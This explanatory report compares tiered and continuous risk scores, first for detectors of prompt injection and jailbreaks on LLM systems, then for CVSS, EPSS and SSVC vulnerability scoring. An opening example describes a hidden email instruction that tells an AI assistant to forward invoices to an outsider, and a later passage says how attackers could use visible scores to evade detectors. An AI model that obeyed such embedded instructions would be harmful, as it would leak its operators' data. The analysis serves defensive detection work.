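# Severity Tiers and Continuous Risk Scores in Detecting Attacks on AI Systems

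## Severity, probability and the choice of a threshold

Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents built on large language models take in a lot of text that their operators did not write, such as users' requests, web pages and emails, and some of it is hostile. A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its own safety rules. Many operators therefore run a detector, which is separate software that examines the text and reports what it finds to a program, a security analyst or another AI agent. The detector is often a guard model, which classifies another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe.

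A detector can report a tier, such as low, medium, high or critical, or a continuous score, which lets the user set a cut-off almost anywhere on the scale. Which format leads to better decisions depends first on what the tier or score represents.

### Three things a risk score can mean

An email assistant reads a company's incoming mail, writes replies and attaches files. One message looks like a supplier's question about a late payment, but near the bottom it contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The detector returns a risk score of 0.7, and a program must then determine what happens to the message.

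The 0.7 could be a severity rating, which measures how bad the consequences would be if the message is what it appears to be. An emptied bank account would rate higher than leaked invoices, but the rating doesn't measure how likely the message is to be an attack. The 0.7 could instead be a probability score, which estimates that likelihood.

The score could also be the model's confidence in its own label. With only two labels, this confidence converts easily into a probability of attack. A confidence of 0.7 in "injection" means a 0.7 probability of attack, while 0.7 in "harmless" means 0.3. A program that keeps the number but drops the label would read the second case as 0.7. With more than two labels, the conversion needs the confidence for every label. For example, if the model gives 0.4 to "jailbreak" and 0.5 to "prompt injection", the probability of some attack is 0.9.

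Commercial products differ in how clearly they separate these meanings. The filter in Google's *Safety and content filters* returns a probability score and a severity score for each category of harm, and divides each score into four levels. In one sample output, a response has a probability score of 0.954 (high) and a severity score of 0.434 (medium) for dangerous content. The same documentation calls the probability a "confidence score". Google's *Safety settings* describes a filter that blocks on probability alone, and warns that "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" may be more severe. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts text into four "confidence" levels and explains high confidence as a high likelihood that the text is hateful.

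Research on attacks has mostly left severity out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of harm, 14 of them with a principled justification. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades attacked agents by the worst action they took, which reveals harm that attack success rates miss. One defence had an attack success rate of zero, but the agent it protected still leaked information across a boundary it should not have crossed.

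### Calibration

A program can treat the 0.7 as a probability only if the score is calibrated, meaning that its values match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the messages that a calibrated detector scores at 0.7 are attacks. Checking this requires many scored messages, which evaluators sort into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). They then compare the average score in each bin with the share of attacks there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the absolute differences, weighted by the number of messages in each bin, so a lower ECE is better.

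Say a test has 1,000 messages. The lowest bin holds 800, with an average score of 0.05, and 2% of them are attacks. The highest bin holds the other 200, with an average score of 0.95, and 75% are attacks. The gaps between average score and attack rate are 0.03 and 0.20, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064.

A common variant compares the model's confidence in its label with how often the label is right. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies this variant to guard models. The two versions can give different figures for the same detector. The label version puts an attack score of 0.1 (harmless, with confidence 0.9) in the same bin as an attack score of 0.9, so errors at the two ends of the scale can cancel out.

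A low ECE also doesn't show that a detector can identify attacks. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that gives every message a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish attacks from safe messages. Biswas (2026) proved in *Confidently Wrong* that if a detector gives m attacks among N messages a score near zero, those misses add at most m/N to the ECE. The ECE can therefore approach zero as attacks become rarer, even though the detector rates each missed attack as almost certainly safe.

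### From a probability to a decision

With a calibrated probability p in hand, the program can work out what to do. Suppose it can only allow the message or block it. Allowing costs nothing if the message is harmless and the full cost of a miss if it is an attack, so the expected cost is p × (cost of a miss). Blocking an attack costs nothing, while blocking a real supplier costs something, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Setting the second below the first and solving for p gives the rule to block when

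p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this threshold, the score at which the action changes. It depends only on the ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss. In an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), false alarms cost four times as much as misses, so the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. For security teams, misses usually cost more than false alarms. If a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 100, the threshold is 20/120, about 0.17, and the program should block many messages that are probably harmless. Elkan similarly notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

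Severity enters this rule as the harm a miss would cause. The email assistant can send files, so a miss could do serious harm and the threshold is low. An assistant that only summarises newsletters could let the same message through at the same probability of attack. When the harm from errors varies from case to case, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes, each case can have its own threshold. A single "risk" number that combines severity with probability makes this adjustment impossible, because nobody downstream can separate the two.

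The derivation uses the true probability, which is unknown in practice. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a decision maker who sees only a calibrated score does best by applying the derived threshold to that score. This guarantee does not hold without calibration. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds fail to guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident. It also criticizes the two-way rule for forcing a decision even where the classifier is unsure.

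*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds on the probability of disease. Under its rule, doctors withhold treatment below the first threshold, treat above the second, and run a further test in between. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to prompt injection, where the corresponding actions are allow, block, and defer to a reviewer.

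For the email assistant, suppose that a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm 20 and a review 2, and that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected loss is 100p for allowing, 2 for review and 20(1 − p) for blocking. Allowing is therefore better than review when p is below 0.02, and blocking is better than review when p is above 0.9.

If three tiers cut at exactly those points replace the score, the program allows messages in the low tier (below 0.02), sends those in the medium tier (0.02 to 0.9) to review and blocks those in the high tier (above 0.9). It takes the same action on every message as it would with the exact score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the equivalent point for two actions, that a classifier with one fixed cut-off needs only two values, one for above the cut-off and one for below.

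A problem arises when a cost changes. Suppose the company lets the assistant approve payments, and a miss now costs 1,000. The expected cost of allowing becomes 1,000p, and the lower cut-off falls from 0.02 to 2/1,000, or 0.002. The upper cut-off stays at 0.9 because it depends only on the costs of review and of a false alarm.

| Probability of attack | Allow, if a miss costs 100 | Allow, if a miss costs 1,000 | Review | Block |
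|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 19.98 |
| 0.015 | 1.5 | 15 | 2 | 19.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 950 | 2 | 1 |

A message at p = 0.015 still carries the tier "low", so the program allows it at an expected cost of 15, when a review would have cost 2. Reviewing every "low" message could cost even more than allowing them all. If 9,900 of 10,000 "low" messages are at p = 0.0005 and the other 100 are at p = 0.015, allowing them all has an expected cost of 6,450, and reviewing them all costs 20,000. With the scores, the program could allow the 9,900 and review the 100, for a total expected cost of 5,150. The detector's maker could move the tier boundary to 0.002, but that would also change the tiers for every other customer, including those for whom a miss still costs 100.

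Counting every review as a fixed loss of 2 makes the middle zone look somewhat better than it is. Lan and colleagues used a language model as the reviewer and set it to miss as few attacks as possible. On the data they used to set it, it wrongly flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs. Sending a message to such a reviewer is nearly the same as blocking it after a delay. The original medical rule can err in the other direction. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the rule treats the further test as a plain yes or no, and that doctors who follow it when the test gives a graded result will test too little.

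### When attacks are rare

The probability p, taken as given so far, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are attacks. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless messages (the false-positive rate). In a million messages, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, is therefore 95/10,094, or about 0.9%.

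In 2000, Axelsson worked through the same problem for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each appearing in ten records. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that at a higher rate, the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms.

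The precision of detectors for AI systems also falls as attacks become rarer. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated that the precision of one of their prompt-injection detectors was 0.893 with 9 harmless inputs per attack and 0.070 with 999. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that scores a random hijacked session higher than a random normal one about 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were hijacked, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

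The base rate also changes what a score means. If a detector's maker calibrated it on a test set that was half attacks, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a message in that set is an attack. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, assuming that attacks and harmless messages look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. In terms of odds, the adjustment is to multiply by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, nine to one becomes 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.0009. With the first set of costs, the email assistant should allow that message. The review zone, from 0.02 to 0.9 in true probability, corresponds to raw scores from about 0.995 to about 0.99999.

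A user with a fine-grained score can make this correction, whereas a user with a tier called "high" can correct only the average for the whole tier. But the scale has to be fine near the cut-off. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, the entire review zone in this example rounds to 100. Google describes its scores as rounded to one decimal place, although its sample output shows eight decimal places, and a score that moved in steps of 0.1 would be too coarse for a cut-off of 0.02.

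### Two sets of tiers in one table

Organisations often combine severity and probability in a risk matrix, a table with probability tiers along one side, severity tiers along the other and a priority in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can put very different risks in the same cell, and it can give a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one.

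For example, suppose a risk matrix divides probability at 0.5 and severity at 500, and ranks a hazard as low priority if it is below both thresholds and medium if it is above only one. A hazard with probability 0.45 and severity 450 ranks low, with an expected loss of 202.5. A hazard with probability 0.05 and severity 600 ranks medium, even though its expected loss is only 30. A hazard with an expected loss of 0.001 would also rank low, the same as the first.

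Cox showed that when severe hazards tend to be the unlikely ones, decisions based on a risk matrix can be worse than random. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common. It could also appear in attack traffic, with many obvious, clumsy jailbreaks and an occasional carefully disguised injection aimed at a payment system. Google's filter contains something close to a risk matrix. In its default mode, the strictest condition for blocking is that either the probability or the severity is high. Read literally, this condition blocks a response with high severity and negligible probability but allows one that is medium on both.

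Cox's argument concerns how well matrices rank risks. Whether people understand matrices better than other formats is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants, found that people do not always understand matrices better than plain text.

### What an ideal reader would choose

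The examples so far are instances of a general result that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. It applies when one signal can be produced from another without knowing anything more about the truth, as tiers can be produced from a score. It implies that an ideal decision maker, who knows how often each value of the signal goes with an attack and always picks the action with the lowest expected loss, never does worse with the original signal than with the one produced from it, whatever loss each outcome carries. This is because anyone who has the score can work out the tier and do exactly what they would have done with the tier alone.

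Conversely, if one signal serves every ideal decision maker at least as well as another in every decision, the second must be a blurred copy of the first. The theorem does not rank a good detector that reports tiers against a poor one that reports decimals, because neither signal is necessarily a blurred copy of the other. "Never worse" also allows for a tie, as with the three tiers cut at 0.02 and 0.9.

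Any case for tiers therefore has to rest on how real detectors and readers depart from this ideal. A reader who takes an uncalibrated score of 0.93 at face value can do worse than one who sees only "high" and knows from experience how often "high" is right. A tired analyst may not hold a steady cut-off on a hundred-point scale, although alert fatigue, the decline in care as false or trivial alerts pile up, can set in with either format. Two teams that must respond in the same way may also find it easier to agree on what "critical" requires than on what to do at 0.87.

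The remaining reason is that an attacker who can see the score for each attempt can reword a message little by little and keep every change that lowers the score. An attacker who sees only "blocked" learns much less from each attempt. Blackwell's decision maker faces no such opponent, because in his setting the truth does not change in response to the signal.

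## CVSS: a decimal score read as four bands

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives security teams a score from 0.0 to 10.0 for the severity of a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. Each score above zero also falls in one of four bands: low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 to 10.0). A US advisory council commissioned the system in 2003, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit organisation, has maintained it since 2005.

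An analyst gives a flaw a CVSS score once, whereas an attack detector scores every message. The CVSS score also differs in leaving out the probability of an attack. But CVSS users have had to choose between a number and a tier for years, and many of the problems they met do not depend on the kind of software.

### From eight answers to one number

To score a flaw in CVSS 3.1, released in 2019, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions. Four cover how easy the flaw is to exploit: how close the attacker must get (from anywhere on the network to physical contact), whether the attack needs special preparation, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. The fifth, "scope", is whether the attack can affect resources beyond the control of the vulnerable component's security authority. The last three cover the loss of confidentiality,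 integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high. A line of text called the vector string records all eight answers.

Wixey, in *Prioritizing patching*, an article for the security company Sophos, works through the score of one real vulnerability, CVE-2023-30063. An attacker can exploit it over the network, with no preparation, no account and no help from a user. Its scope is unchanged. Confidentiality is lost completely, while integrity and availability are unaffected. Each answer has a fixed numerical value, and NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine the values as follows:

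Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.595

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

The vulnerability is therefore "high". CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so a total of 7.41 would also have become 7.5. If the attack had needed a user's help, 0.62 would have replaced the last 0.85. The total would then have been 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5, or "medium". When the scope changes, a different formula applies, with a term raised to the 15th power. The CVSS specification does not explain why the equations take this form.

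The eight questions allow 2,592 combinations of answers, but the scale has only 101 values. An essay on dotat.at reports that running every combination through the formula gives no score between 0.0 and 1.6, which leaves at most 86 values in use. Real scores cluster even more, and the essay shows the same four spikes in data from 2019 to 2021, at 7.5, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.8.

Each step discards information, so in Blackwell's terms the score is a garbling of the vector string and the band is a garbling of the score. A score of 8.8 can describe a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit if a user clicks on something, or one that needs no click but is open only to attackers on the local network. A company that trusts everyone on its local network would fix the first flaw sooner, but it can't tell the two apart from the score or the band.

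### Where the decimals come from

The bands helped to determine the scores. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how the maintainers built version 3. Experts first answered the eight questions for a set of real vulnerabilities and sorted the vulnerabilities into five severity levels. The maintainers then gave a team of mathematicians a target range of scores for each level, and the team looked for an equation that would put every vulnerability in its range. They found no equation that fit every range exactly, and the maintainers accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the target range.

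Version 4.0, released in November 2023, uses expert comparisons instead of such an equation. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the developers sorted 15 million combinations of answers into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared combinations representing the groups, which produced an order from least to most severe. They also decided where in that order each band should begin, so that the bands would stay compatible with those of version 3. Finally, the developers fitted the groups in each band into its score range, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for critical.

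A lookup table now gives the score of the most severe combination in each group, and milder combinations score slightly lower. The method splits the answers into five sets and averages the deductions across them. Suppose a group scores 8.0 and the next group down scores 7.0 in every set. A combination that lies halfway down its group on one set and at the top on the other four loses (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.1 and scores 7.9. FIRST intends this deduction to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, so the last decimal place can reflect differences too small for the experts to tell apart reliably.

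In both versions, experts supplied tiers or an order, and the decimals came afterwards. A flaw that scores 10.0 is worse than one that scores 5.0, but the method gives no basis for calling it twice as bad. The dotat.at essay objects to averaging CVSS scores for the same reason. The score also can't be used as the loss from a missed attack in an expected-loss calculation, which depends on how many times worse one outcome is than another.

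CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* uses decision tables to turn the answers into a band and provides no numerical score. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities.

### Is 8.9 high or critical?

A CVSS score of 8.9 is "high" and a score of 9.0 is "critical", although they differ by only 0.1 points, the smallest step on the scale. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* argues that the scores are not precise enough to support such a sharp line. It treats them as accurate to plus or minus 0.5 points and concludes that a score of 8.9 is 60% high and 40% critical.

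The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution centred on 8.9. If 0.5 is the standard deviation, the line at 9.0 is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations above the score, which gives a 58% chance of high and a 42% chance of critical. Other readings of "plus or minus 0.5" give somewhat different answers. If the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 8.4 to 9.4, the chance of critical is 40%. If the range of plus or minus 0.5 covers 95% of a normal distribution, the chance is about 35%.

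All three calculations misread the 0.5. It is the largest accepted distance between a vulnerability's score and the band in which experts had placed it, and Mell and colleagues point out that it does not mean scores are accurate to within half a point. A vulnerability that experts called high has a deviation of zero if it scores 7.1, which is inside the band, and 0.4 if it scores 9.3, because the band ends at 8.9. An 8.9 could therefore belong to a vulnerability that experts considered critical, but the 0.5 does not measure how often this happens, so it cannot support the 60 to 40 split.

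Mell and colleagues also measured how well the formula matches expert opinion. Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared, in pairs, the 66 combinations of answers that account for 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An algorithm merged their rankings by vote. The researchers then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that fully agreed with the merged ranking. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and no official score was more than 0.20 points from its correct band.

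The errors are small, but the experts belonged to the group whose opinion the formula was built to reproduce. They also started from the same eight answers, so the test did not cover mistakes in those answers.

### When analysts give different answers

Those mistakes can be much larger than the supposed margin of 0.5. A flaw scores 9.8 if an attacker can exploit it over the network with no preparation, account or user action, and it causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If an analyst decides instead that a user must do something first, or that the attacker must be on the local network, the score drops to 8.8. Either change alone lowers the score by twice the supposed margin and moves the flaw from critical to high.

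In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested how often analysts disagree. They first held a discussion with three experienced evaluators and surveyed another 18, partly to find which questions cause trouble. Their main online survey had 196 CVSS users. They planned for each user to score four vulnerabilities, because people who scored ten in the earlier survey had felt drained.

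The participants disagreed about three of the eight questions: how close the attacker must get, whether a user must take part, and whether the scope changes. They disagreed even about very common flaws, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Missing context probably does not explain much of this disagreement. In the earlier survey, these three questions drew few comments about missing context, whereas answers about preparation, privileges and impact depended heavily on context. However, the researchers looked for types of vulnerability that might be scored inconsistently, so they may have found more disagreement than there is in everyday work.

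Nine months later, 59 volunteers scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. This is a percentage of people, so someone who changed one rating out of four presumably counts the same as someone who changed all four. If each rating was equally likely to change, independently of the others, a chance of about 25% per rating would produce the 68%, since 1 − 0.75⁴ is 0.68. Even 25% is high for a scheme meant to give comparable results.

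Wunder and colleagues found that correct scoring had more to do with the questions than with the evaluators' work experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of participants had never read. About 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

Reporting only the band would hide small disagreements within a band, but it would not prevent a jump from 9.8 (Critical) to 8.8 (High). The vector string is more helpful because a second analyst can see which answer produced the score and dispute only that answer.

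### Duties that begin at a cut-off

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds businesses that handle card payments. Version 4.0, as Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* quotes it, requires them to scan their systems from outside after any significant change and to resolve every vulnerability that scores 4.0 or higher on CVSS.

This rule has a single fixed cut-off, so most of the scale is irrelevant to it. According to Risk Based Prioritization, more than 96% of published vulnerabilities are medium or above, so unless the scans turn up an unusual mix, the rule requires fixing nearly everything they find.

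FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services for the US government, used the version 3 base score in the NVD as a vulnerability's "original risk rating", according to scanning requirements quoted in *Risk Based Prioritization*. If there was no version 3 score, it accepted a version 2 score or, if there was neither, the scanner's own score. But version 2 had no critical band, and its high band ran from 7.0 to 10.0, as NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* shows, so a score of 9.5 is "high" under version 2 and "critical" under version 3.

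The larger problem is the word "risk". FIRST describes the base score as a measure of severity that assumes a reasonable worst case, and its user guide advises against using it alone to assess risk. Risk Based Prioritization estimates that more than half of published vulnerabilities are high or critical, while attackers exploit about 5%. (A separate score, EPSS, estimates the probability of exploitation.)

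The bands are also too crowded for setting priorities. About 15% of vulnerabilities are critical and 40% high, and Wixey cites research in which the median organisation could fix 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. If that organisation had 1,000 open vulnerabilities in those proportions, fixing the 150 critical ones would take the whole month, and the 400 high ones would be left unranked. Decimal scores would only partly rank them, because many would share a score of 7.5, 7.8 or 8.8.

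### curl's objection and the replies

The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, have given up on CVSS. In his blog post *CVSS is dead to us*, project lead Daniel Stenberg explains that curl runs in more than twenty billion installations, but the CVSS questions leave out whether a flaw affects only a few users or an unusual platform. Curl's security team instead discusses each flaw and rates it low, medium, high or critical.

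Curl's vulnerabilities can still receive CVSS scores, because the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may add one when a vulnerability record lacks it. In late 2024 CISA gave a score of 9.1 to CVE-2024-11053, which curl had rated low, and security websites began to report a critical flaw in curl. Stenberg urged CISA to at least lower the score to 5.3, which he could get the calculator to produce. Within ninety minutes CISA had changed it to 3.4. He took the speed and size of the change as proof that the scoring is arbitrary.

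Several readers commented under the post that CISA, not CVSS, had made the mistake. Others noted that CVSS has always had optional "environmental" questions, which users are supposed to answer to rescore a flaw for their own systems. A member of the group that maintains CVSS conceded that one assessment can hardly fit every platform, and said the group was discussing separate scores for each. Stenberg answered that no single score will ever work for every environment.

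Defenders quoted in CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* also put much of the blame on how people use the scores. Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat criticised the "blind faith" that one organisation's score holds everywhere. Sasha Romanosky, who helped create CVSS, accepted that converting qualitative answers to numbers will always be imperfect, but had not yet seen anyone produce anything better.

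Rescoring can change a score significantly. In an example from Risk Based Prioritization, a vulnerability scores 9.3 under version 4.0 if attackers are exploiting it, 8.9 if someone has published a demonstration but no attacks are known, and 8.1 if neither is known. A user who leaves that question blank gets the worst case, 9.3. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends filling in such details, but this takes time and information that many users lack.

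The curl case is weaker evidence for tiers than it appears. Curl's "low" was more accurate than CISA's 9.1 because the people who chose it knew the code, and they could have chosen a sensible number too. CISA's corrected score of 3.4 is also in the low band. A single tier for twenty billion installations has the same defect as a single number, because a flaw that is harmless to most users may be serious for a few.

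Numbers also have a practical advantage. In a comment on Stenberg's post, a developer of scanning software said CVSS was a terrible measure of severity but often the only one he could reliably extract from vulnerability records. Curl publishes its own tier in its records, but the tier was missing from the central database's copy, so his program could not read it from that copy.

### Fewer second opinions from 2026

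The NVD used to provide a check on severity scores from software makers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, scored every vulnerability itself, even when the organisation that submitted it had already supplied a score. NIST ended this practice on 15 April 2026 and now adds a second score only in particular cases, such as when a user requests one by email (NIST, 2026).

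NIST has also stopped trying to analyse every submission promptly. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its staff could not keep up, even though they processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025. They now concentrate on vulnerabilities that could do widespread harm, and list the rest as "lowest priority" with no immediate plan to add details. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that the institute was asking for ideas for modernising the database.

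Anyone with a rule tied to "the NVD score" will therefore more often find the submitter's score, or none. Losing the second score matters because trained evaluators disagree so much. A reader who saw scores of 9.8 and 8.8 for the same flaw could at least tell that the correct score was in doubt.

### Severity schemes for AI systems

The questions that divided evaluators are also hard to answer for prompt injection. Suppose the email assistant obeys the hidden instruction and forwards the ten invoices. The attacker works over the network and needs no account or preparation. If an analyst treats the leak as a total loss of confidentiality and answers "none" for user interaction and "unchanged" for scope, the answers match those for CVE-2023-30063, and the score is again 7.5.

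But the user may have asked the assistant to go through the inbox, which could count as interaction. The invoices may also be on a separate file server, in which case the scope arguably changes. The version 3.1 formula gives these results:

| User interaction | Scope | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 7.5 | High |
| Required | Unchanged | 6.5 | Medium |
| None | Changed | 8.6 | High |
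| Required | Changed | 7.4 | High |

An analyst who considered ten invoices only a partial loss of confidentiality would lower the first score from 7.5 to 5.3. Version 4.0 makes some of these judgments easier by distinguishing passive from active user interaction and replacing the scope question with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems. Wunder and colleagues tested only version 3.1, so their results don't show whether analysts agree more often under the new questions.

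Severity schemes for AI systems have used both numerical scores and named levels. The security non-profit OWASP has developed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. It also considers features of AI agents, such as how independently they act and which tools they can use, but it builds on a CVSS base score, so any disagreement about the CVSS answers carries over into the result. Microsoft's severity classification for AI vulnerabilities uses named levels, such as critical and important, which depend on the type of attack and what it lets the attacker do. Named levels avoid the false precision of decimals, but an analyst must still decide how much harm an injected instruction could cause.

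## EPSS and SSVC: a probability and a decision tree in place of CVSS

A CVSS score rates how bad a vulnerability could be, but a security team also needs to know whether anyone is likely to attack it and what to do about it. Two newer systems address these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes alongside CVSS, gives the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2019, an analyst answers a few questions and arrives at an instruction such as "Act" instead of a number.

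### What EPSS predicts

An EPSS score estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will observe exploitation of a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST updates the scores daily. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, points out that the prediction covers any attempt against any system in the wild. A score of 0.3 therefore does not mean that a particular company has a 30% chance of an attack.

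According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), the EPSS model's inputs include the software's vendor, the vulnerability's age, keywords in its description, its CVSS metric values, online mentions and published attack code. A few security monitoring companies supply data on exploitation from sensors on their customers' networks. The model learns which inputs tend to go with exploitation, and a calibration step turns its output into probabilities.

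The first version of EPSS used 16 variables and was simple enough for a spreadsheet. The third, in 2023, used about 1,500, according to *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, the company that now produces the scores. Version 4, released in 2025, added attacks by malware, and its developers collect evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month.

The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares it with version 4 on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. A perfect model would score 1.0 and random guessing about 0.025. On the same data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633.

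EPSS scores are limited by what the sensors can observe. Pete Allor of Red Hat told CyberScoop that EPSS was very good on Microsoft and Adobe products but lacked visibility into open-source software and routers from companies such as Cisco and Juniper. If nobody is monitoring a product, a low score can accurately predict how little exploitation the sensors will record but underestimate how much will occur.

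### What a cut-off costs

A team can choose a cut-off on the EPSS scale and fix every vulnerability above it. The developers describe the result of this rule with three figures. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule selects.

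Empirical Security compared EPSS version 4 with a common CVSS rule on about 239,000 vulnerabilities. The CVSS rule, which is to fix everything with a score of 7.0 or higher, would have selected about 121,000 of them. An EPSS cut-off that caught roughly the same share of exploited vulnerabilities would have selected about 14,000. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* gives approximate figures for specific cut-offs, taken from a report that FIRST and the Cyentia Institute published in July 2024, before version 4.

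| Rule | Coverage | Efficiency | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or higher | 74.6% | about 6% | 50.7% |
| EPSS version 4, matched to that coverage | about 75% | 47% | 6% |
| EPSS 0.1 or higher (2024) | 80% | 50% | roughly 6% |
| EPSS 0.6 or higher (2024) | about 60% | 80% | roughly 3% |

The last two effort figures are estimates from the other columns. Effort equals coverage times the share of all vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in the period, divided by efficiency. The CVSS row gives a share of 0.06 × 0.507 / 0.746, or about 4%. The effort at a cut-off of 0.1 is then 0.8 × 0.04 / 0.5, or 6.4%. The true figures for 2024 were probably lower, because version 4 counts attacks that earlier versions missed.

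Raising the EPSS cut-off from 0.1 to 0.6 roughly halves a team's work but doubles the share of exploited vulnerabilities it misses, from 20% to 40%. Each team can choose its own cut-off because FIRST publishes the probabilities. However, these figures describe the whole catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a company that runs unusual software could get quite different results.

Koscinski and colleagues reached a much less favourable verdict on EPSS. Of the vulnerabilities they examined in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, fewer than 20% had ever scored above 0.5 before CISA added them. More than 22% had no EPSS score before exploitation, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026).

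This figure differs from the 60% coverage at a cut-off of 0.6 because the two measure different things. Coverage includes old vulnerabilities that attackers use month after month, for which attack code and online discussion have had time to build up. Koscinski and colleagues measured the warning that EPSS gave before a vulnerability entered the catalogue, when a forecast is most useful.

A low score isn't necessarily wrong just because the vulnerability is later exploited. If the scores are calibrated, about 100 of 10,000 vulnerabilities scored at 0.01 should be exploited, compared with about 60 of 100 scored at 0.6. But a team that waits for a score of 0.5 will often act too late.

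A fixed cut-off can also change its meaning when the model changes. Empirical Security's *EPSS* compares the effort each cut-off required under versions 3 and 4, and the two curves cross at a score of about 0.025. The switch to version 4 therefore gave teams more or fewer vulnerabilities to fix, depending on which side of that score their cut-off was. The company attributes the shift to the new data, especially on malware. Both versions could have been well calibrated, because "exploitation" covered more kinds of activity in version 4.

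### A 10% chance in the 88th percentile

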